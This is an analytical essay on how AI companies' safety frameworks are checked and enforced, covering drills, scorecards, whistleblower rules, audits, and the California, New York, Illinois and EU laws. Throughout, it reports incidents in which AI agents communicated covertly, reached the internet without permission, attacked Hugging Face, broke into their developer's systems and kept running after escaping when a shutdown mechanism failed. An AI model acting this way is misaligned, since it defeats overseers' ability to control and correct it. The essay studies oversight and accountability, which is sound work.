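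In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for surviving nuclear war, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and cleaning up huge oil spills. Clarke called many of them "fantasy documents", meaning plans that an organisation could not carry out. The planners had little or no experience of such disasters, so they borrowed from events they did understand, for instance by treating an enormous spill as a larger version of a small one. The plans served to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that the danger was under control.

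One of Clarke's main cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The oil industry's detailed response plan promised equipment at the scene within about five hours, but the barge that was supposed to carry it was under repair and took more than ten hours to arrive. Even if it had arrived on time, it could not have recovered most of the oil.

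People who write fantasy documents often believe them, but the documents don't connect what they promise to the means of doing it. OpenAI's April 2025 duty to halt development at the Critical level partly fit this description, because the company had not defined the safeguards that would let it resume or built a reliable way to stop every job. Its November 2026 arrangements have a better basis because they respond to failures that happened. They could still mislead if the next failure is of another kind, such as a model that behaves well during every test and causes harm only after employees start using it.

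### What pandemic planning achieved

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. Federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals responded to an imaginary influenza that began in China, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report from October 2019, which the New York Times published the following March, found that agencies were unsure who was in charge, the government lacked a clear source of money for the response, and the country could not make enough protective equipment and medicines.

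Several of these problems returned in the spring of 2020, when states competed with one another for masks and ventilators and federal agencies again disagreed about their roles. The exercise had predicted the difficulties well but had fixed almost none of them. Only about three months passed between the draft report and the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, which was too little time to build factories. But agreeing on who was in charge did not require building anything, and earlier exercises had raised similar concerns.

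The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then suffered high death rates from COVID-19. Abbey and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the rankings of 36 wealthy countries with their early results and found that the index did not predict how well they coped. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a Lancet study of 177 countries, found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths. It did find that countries with higher trust in government and in other people tended to have fewer infections.

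These comparisons have a serious weakness. A country with few laboratories records fewer of its deaths, so poor preparation can look like success, and rich countries have older populations, whom the virus killed more often. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2023) adjusted for under-reporting and age, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States did far worse than its score implied. Some of the team worked for an organisation behind the index and so had an interest in the result, but the adjustments are reasonable.

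The later study weakens the claim that preparation is useless. The American case is still a reason to be cautious about scoring AI companies by their published frameworks, because the United States scored highest in the world but failed to use much of what it had.

### Drills for AI incidents

Some AI companies promised early on to practise for emergencies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) provided for safety drills, and *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supported them as a way to test how the company's culture would hold up in an emergency. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised exercises for several situations, including a pause in training and the theft of a model. If OpenAI held such drills, they did not prevent the shutdown failure of September 2026.

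The best-documented government drills are the first two AI exercises held by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in June and September 2024. Both were tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis without touching real systems. Such a discussion can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not that an automatic shutdown is broken. Officials and AI companies worked through cyber incidents involving AI systems, and the main lesson was about who should tell whom, how soon and in what detail. The agency turned this into a playbook for voluntary information sharing in January 2025.

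OpenAI's continual attacks on its own barriers are closer to a real drill because they use working systems. But they test only whether a model can escape, and the September failure happened after the model had escaped. A company could test its response to an escape by staging a harmless breach without warning the staff on duty and timing how long the model keeps running.

Such tests would have to be frequent. If a shutdown mechanism can break at any time and nobody notices until the next drill, the fault stays hidden on average for half the interval between drills, which is six months with yearly drills and about two weeks with monthly ones. OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure between July and September 2026, and each change could have disconnected an alarm from the switch it was supposed to operate.

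## Checking from outside whether a plan is followed

A company can learn from a drill whether its plan works, but outsiders learn the result only if the company publishes it. Laws have not yet solved this problem. In August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a California Assembly hearing on AI and cybersecurity that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, Mission Local reported.

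Outsiders can read what a company publishes, score it against a list of criteria, hear from its employees, investigate at its invitation, or audit it under a law that requires the company to give them access. Each method generally gives them more access than the one before, but so far companies have controlled most of what outsiders see.

### Reading what companies publish

Public documents are most useful for checking promises to publish something, because anyone can see when a promised document is missing. For example, xAI's framework committed the company to sharing test results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that usually contains them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case of a company not following its own framework.

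Readers can also compare two documents from the same company. For its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the model's system card. If OpenAI had left the weakness of its monitoring out of the system card, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of a set of AI promises. The researchers scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments, which were made from July 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator from the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed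 on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

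The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. The paper gives the average for this area as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Even if all five companies that scored above zero had reached 66.7%, the average would have been only

5 × 66.7% ÷ 16 ≈ 20.8%.

Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half made no models that produce either, and most of these companies got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms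 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Whether silence means failure

A zero under this method may mean only that the company published nothing, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company can have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the companies also did little model development, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

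How much silence reveals depends on how often a company that keeps its promise would publish the evidence. Suppose that 60% of companies keep a certain promise, and that 90% of those publish proof. The chance that a silent company is keeping the promise is then

(0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40) ≈ 13%.

If only 20% of the companies that keep the promise publish proof, the chance is about 55%, barely lower than before anyone looked.

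Programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws are close to the 90% case, because they work only if outsiders know about them. Eight companies scored zero in this area, and most of them probably had no such programme for AI. Security is closer to the 20% case, so the 17% average is weak evidence of how well companies protect their models. It does show that many companies could disclose more, because for each security indicator at least one company had published enough to get the point.

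Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilling them, and suggest that companies report on their progress six months after signing. A company that didn't report would then be breaking its commitment, regardless of what it was doing in private.

### Scoring documents and asking experts

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in 12 safety frameworks, without checking whether the companies keep those promises. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

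The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high, one that older industries took decades to reach. But they also reflect specific gaps. Hardly any company described a way to look for kinds of risk it had not already listed, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

The criteria reward firm wording, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". This helped Meta finish ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a rival scorecard that also counts safety research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can therefore score well by writing detailed promises it does not keep, or score badly because it describes good practices vaguely.

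The researchers disclose that their employer, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in the ranking with 24%. They scored the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company later dropped.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies using expert opinion. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

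The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Anyone can check this finding by comparing old and new editions of the companies' frameworks. The grades are harder to check. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the panel disagreed. The institute chose the experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, but at least one of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The index's section on safety frameworks also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

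Anthropic scored 80% on the White House commitments and 34% for its framework, and the experts gave it a C+. These results are consistent because the first measures published evidence of conduct, the second measures the content of a document, and the third is expert opinion. None of them comes from watching the company at work. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. By then, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the company had not told the public.

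### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its documents. Fortune's report on the Superalignment team's missing computing power, for example, relied on people familiar with the team. But an employee usually knows about only part of the company and may lose their job for speaking up.

SB 53 gives the broadest protection to reports of lawbreaking. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee with reasonable cause to believe a company is violating the law can report it to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate. Violations include ignoring the framework the law requires, failing to report a critical safety incident, and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Employees have less protection when they report a breach of a purely voluntary policy, because breaking such a policy is not necessarily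 illegal.

For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. An OpenAI employee who saw agents leaving messages for one another in May 2026 would therefore have had to judge whether that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

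SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts of the bill covered both contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower definition to amendments in early September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Companies had worried about their trade secrets, and Gandhi argued that protecting too many people might lead to more misuse of the protections.

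The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. SB 53 does neither, but the outlet overstates the difference when it lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee can warn of a future catastrophe, and any employee can report a violation that has not hurt anyone. SB 53 does not protect employees who warn about smaller dangers that are legal, such as one that might kill 20 people.

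Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and brief its directors every quarter. This could have helped OpenAI's staff pass on what they noticed in May. However, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to report risks, has criticised California's approach for not setting deadlines for a response. The EU's whistleblower rules set deadlines of seven days and three months.

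The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a trivial amount for a large frontier developer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks lawsuits could be a stronger deterrent, since the law makes it easier for employees who sue to prove their case. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's unclear remedies will make such lawsuits long and expensive.

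Employees may also have a lot of money at stake in company shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that people leaving stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 does not mention such agreements, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions. But New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger to even one person. A contractor who tests AI models may therefore be safer reporting a danger in New York than in California, despite California's special rules for AI.

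### Investigators who need an invitation

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside researchers examine some of its internal records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

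OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' unauthorised messages in May and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed.

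The investigators also agreed not to examine:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had gone
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Within these limits, the investigation could explain the agents' behaviour but could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its safety plan. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job, but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

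OpenAI could refuse the investigators access. They could not search its systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

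In practice, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The number of agent transcripts they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300. To check this larger set, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. This was a sensible check, but because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the check was better at catching mistakes than deliberate omissions.

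Investigators who depend on invitations also have a reason to be lenient. METR admitted knowing that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents. It said this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and handling redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Companies had even more control over an earlier review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any of them could withdraw partway through for any reason, so a company that expected a bad result could have left before publication. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

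### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. California's SB 53 does not require them, though the vetoed SB 1047 would have. The Illinois requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company must then have an audit every year and give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for it.

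The company chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, explains that the auditor cannot have any other financial interest in the company and that the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent a company from paying extra for a favourable report. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason not to upset the client.

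There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way outside auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

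The Illinois auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under this standard, a company could presumably pass despite a minor lapse, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It is less clear whether a company should pass if it meets nearly all its duties but omits one vital safeguard. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but these offer limited help because standards for managing AI risk are still new.

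The law requires a company to follow its own framework, so the audit should show whether it did. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily if it covers the topics the law requires.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to make sure it complies. This may be the most useful part of the audit. If a company promises in its framework that it can shut down a dangerous model, an auditor could ask when anyone last tested the shutdown and who is on duty to use it. An auditor who had asked OpenAI those questions in early September 2026 might have found the fault in its automatic shutdown before the escape later that month.

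Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to read the full version.

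Illinois could fix both weaknesses without changing what the auditors examine. A state agency could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fee charged to the companies, much as in the Gujarat experiment. It could also receive the full reports in confidence, so that someone other than the company and its auditor would know what was redacted.

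## Laws that require companies to follow their published plans

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make it illegal for a company to break its own safety plan. The laws require the company to write, publish and follow a plan, but leave most of its content to the company. An auditor's finding that a company has broken its plan matters more when doing so is illegal.

### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

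California's SB 53 was the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must write a framework that covers ten topics listed by the California Legislature. These include how it sets thresholds for model abilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law mostly doesn't require the approach to be a good one.

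The company must publish the framework on its website. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Readers can then compare these summaries with the framework, as the Midas Project did for its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

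Because the developer must also "comply with" the framework, each firm commitment in it is in effect a legal requirement. A company that commits to testing its models every three months and then lets four months pass has broken SB 53, even if the delay put nobody in danger. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, it had broken only a voluntary policy, and the main consequence was that it admitted the delay on a web page.

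SB 53 also bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exemption protects only the statement, so a company that honestly misreads its framework may still have broken the framework. OpenAI published its reading of the disputed safeguards clause on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. That would help it against a charge of misleading the public, but would not settle whether it had complied.

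If a large frontier developer breaks any of these duties, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that finds a breach can only complain about it. The penalty doesn't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, even though they must also report critical safety incidents.

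### Four laws compared

New York and Illinois copied most of this design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the Washington think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups the three state laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The final text of New York's RAISE Act is in State Senate bill *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315 became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

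The EU's AI Act instead places duties directly on developers, who can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the full duties** | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Developers with a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations, or one the AI Office designates |
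| **What they must write** | Framework on ten topics, a report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use | Same, with the framework "in detail", plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts and a yearly outside audit | Technical documentation; under the code, also a safety framework and a report on each model |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
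| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who enforces it** | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the financial regulator handles missing ownership statements | Attorney general; the emergency management agency handles missing ownership statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
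| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

New York and Illinois have a stricter deadline for reporting incidents than California, partly because the reporting period can start earlier. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it starts no later than when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. For the attack on Hugging Face, a 72-hour rule would have set the deadline at 23 July 2026 instead of 4 August. All three states define an incident the same way, however, and a stricter deadline does not apply to events outside that definition.

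New York's AI office can also write rules that require companies to report or publish more, including after an incident, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. Large developers must pay the New York office's costs, and Illinois has a similar arrangement. This funding should make it easier for the New York office to hire specialists, provided it can match AI companies' salaries.

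In practice, companies may follow the strictest state's rules in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard because frontier developers offer their models nationwide. A company that must tell New York about an incident within 72 hours has little to gain by waiting another 12 days to tell California. The same reasoning suggests it will write one framework that satisfies all three states.

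CSIS concluded that Europe's rules cover more models and more risks than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and damage to the environment. The bigger difference is that the AI Act itself requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce those models' risks, whatever their own frameworks promise. Developers therefore cannot shrink their legal duties by writing modest plans, though they may still argue about how much they must reduce the risks.

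### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of having to pay, multiplied by the size of the fine, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule:

p × F > G

p is the chance, F is the fine and G is the gain. The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about penalties standard in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before it has installed a safeguard that its framework promises. If the chance of detection is even, and detection always leads to the full fine, the fine must exceed

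$50 million ÷ 0.5 = $100 million.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. If a company gains $50 million by breaking its published plan and has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most $500,000, or 1% of the gain. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would still net $49 million.

An even chance is also a high estimate of p, because someone has to notice the breach, the attorney general has to decide to sue, and a court has to agree that the company broke its framework. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 80%, then p is 20% and the fine must exceed $250 million. A vaguely worded framework lowers the chance that the court will agree, since the company can argue that it never promised what the attorney general says it did.

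A $1 million fine may be enough, though, to enforce duties that cost little to meet. A company that would save $100,000 by not writing a risk report has little reason to skip it if it faces an even chance of a $1 million fine. SB 53's penalties therefore suit its publishing and reporting duties much better than they suit a promise to hold back a valuable model.

Earlier versions of both laws set larger fines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But even a $10 million fine would fall far short of deterring the company in the example, which would face an expected loss of $5 million against a gain of $50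 million.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have come closer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the bill tied penalties to the cost of computing power, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, the first fine could have reached $100 million, the break-even point in the example, and the next could have reached $300 million. Unlike a fixed fine, which matters less each year, such a penalty also grows as models become more expensive.

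### What the formula leaves out

The American maximums apply to each violation, so a company that breaks several promises could owe more. At even odds of paying the maximum for all of them, it would take 101 violations in California to outweigh a $50 million gain. In New York and Illinois, where later violations cost more, it would take 35:

0.5 × ($1 million + 34 × $3 million) = $51.5 million.

If a company runs a model for 60 days without a promised safeguard, it is unclear whether a court would count one violation or 60. New York and Illinois specify a fine of $1,000 a day for a company that fails to file its ownership statement. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that legislators would have written "each day" into the main penalty clause if they had wanted daily penalties there too.

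The damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation could deter it more than any of these fines. In the example, with a $1 million fine and even odds, that damage would have to exceed $99 million to deter the company, which is only about 0.02% of the value of a company worth $500 billion. Critics already accuse AI companies of breaking promises, but the companies can reply that the wording was ambiguous or the circumstances had changed. A court judgment would take away that reply. It might also worry customers who have to answer for their suppliers, such as banks and government agencies.

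If a court orders a company to withdraw a model, the company loses the gain from releasing it. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, while its whistleblower rules expressly let employees ask a court for an order. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, so California's attorney general might still seek an order against a developer under the state's general law on unlawful business practices, but how a court would respond is uncertain. The EU's AI Office can directly require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

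European fines also grow with the company. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could owe up to 3% of it, or $300 million. A 50% chance of paying that is an expected loss of $150 million, three times the gain in the example. At those odds, the expected loss from the maximum fine exceeds the gain for any company with turnover above about $3.3 billion. But 3% is a ceiling, and the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. A regulator that always fined far below the ceiling would deter much less than these figures suggest.

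### The incentive to promise less

The main objection to requiring companies to follow their published plans is that a company can avoid breaking its promises by making weaker ones. Its framework could say "We will test every frontier model before internal use and every three months afterwards," which is easy to check and easy to break. Or it could say "We evaluate our models at intervals appropriate to the risk," which is almost impossible to break. Both sentences describe how the company approaches testing, but a careful lawyer would recommend the second.

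OpenAI's public commitment to halt development of a Critical model is missing from the document it uses to comply with SB 53. The omission could be ordinary legal caution, but it means that a state cannot simply enforce a company's strictest public promise.

The law still partly covers promises that companies move into voluntary documents. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If a company announced that it had paused a dangerous model while the model was still running, it could be liable even if its legally required framework never mentioned a pause. The ban is less useful against broken promises, because a company that sincerely meant to pause and later changed its mind may not have made a false statement.

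One reply to the objection is that the company must cover all ten topics. The penalty applies if it fails to publish a "compliant document", so a company whose framework omitted security would break the law. New York's version is a little stronger because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. An attorney general could argue that the sentence about appropriate intervals is not detailed enough.

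But the required topics set no level of safety. According to the California committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside testing, but CSIS notes that using outsiders is still optional. None of the ten topics clearly requires a company to look for new kinds of risk either, a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

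Defenders can also argue that once every large developer has to address the same topics, readers can compare the frameworks and see which company promises least. If a company weakens its framework, it must publish the new text with a justification. But publicity does not always prevent a company from weakening its commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though the whole industry could see it do so. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the company has 30 days to publish it, so it could arguably weaken a rule, act on the weaker version and explain the change four weeks later. The attorney general might answer that the company had to follow the published text until it replaced it. SB 53 does not make clear which version applies before the new text is published.

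Illinois adds audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes them as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Audits make broken promises harder to hide, which raises p. They do little about weak promises and might even encourage vague wording, because a company that expects close inspection has more reason to write promises it cannot break.

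Larger fines have the same side effect. When the maximum fine is $1 million, a company saves little by making its framework vaguer, and it may keep firm promises in the text because customers and recruits like them. A $100 million fine would give the company a good reason to follow through on those promises, but an equally good reason to delete them. Raising the fine by itself could therefore improve compliance while weakening the plans.

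The solution is for someone other than the company to write part of the plan's content. SB 1047 would have done this for shutdowns by requiring that, before training a model, developers be able to shut it down fully. A mechanism of this kind failed at OpenAI in September 2026. The requirement was among the most controversial parts of the bill, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. A legislature that writes technical details into law may choose the wrong ones, and a bill with too many may not pass. As a compromise, Europe leaves such details to its code of practice, which experts can revise more quickly than a law. American states could partly achieve this by requiring developers to meet recognised safety standards once good ones exist. At present, developers only have to describe how they incorporate such standards.

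### The case for "trust but verify"

The fullest defence of the Californian approach is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others. It argues that because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose what they find. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the evidence to write better laws.

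If SB 53 is meant to inform legislators rather than guarantee good safeguards, a vague framework does not mean the law has failed, because it shows legislators which companies will not commit themselves and where they need to set a minimum. This argument is reasonable for the first few years of a law, but it gets weaker the longer legislators have the information without using it. The information is also of little help if a catastrophe happens before they act on it.

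The study's contributors know the subject well, but some have connections to the organisations concerned. One author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the earlier California report that proposed "trust but verify". After working on the study, he joined Anthropic, another author, Michael Chen, moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, joined OpenAI. The study does not claim that SB 53 is sufficient. It recommends that California build up its capacity to test and assess models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

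So far California has mostly trusted companies' reports rather than checked them. The Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers submit incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. The public can also report incidents there. But companies can refuse if the office asks for more, because SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary.

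The law's confidentiality rules help explain why Rebecca Bauer-Kahan found it unclear whether anyone was complying. She could read the published frameworks and model reports, as anyone can, but incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature but does not have to, and internal-use summaries are not among the documents the law lists for sharing. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. A confidential briefing for legislators would protect the same information and still let them judge whether the law was working.

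Enforcement has not cleared up the uncertainty. New York and Illinois cannot have penalised anyone under laws that take effect in January 2027, and the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California can impose a penalty only through a lawsuit, which would be hard to keep quiet. Mission Local's account of the state's response to the Hugging Face attack mentions an investigation by the attorney general, Rob Bonta, but no penalty.

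Bonta's investigation could still test the law, even though the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. A large developer must do what its framework says about risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If OpenAI's legal framework made a firm promise about these risks and its staff did not keep it in June or July, the company could owe a penalty for that alone. If the wording was loose, Bonta may find a serious safety failure that did not violate the law.

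From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. These will be the first official figures on how companies are using SB 53's reporting channels. If the first report lists no incidents, that could mean that nothing dangerous happened, that dangerous incidents fell outside the law's definition, or that a company failed to report one.

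## Lawsuits, agreements with the state and liability

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and a series of similar incidents. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than modern AI.

A public pledge is usually not a contract, so nobody could have sued Anthropic merely for dropping its promise to pause. But a company may be deceiving the public if it describes safeguards it does not have, and it may have to pay for harm it causes others even if it never promised anything.

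### California's claims

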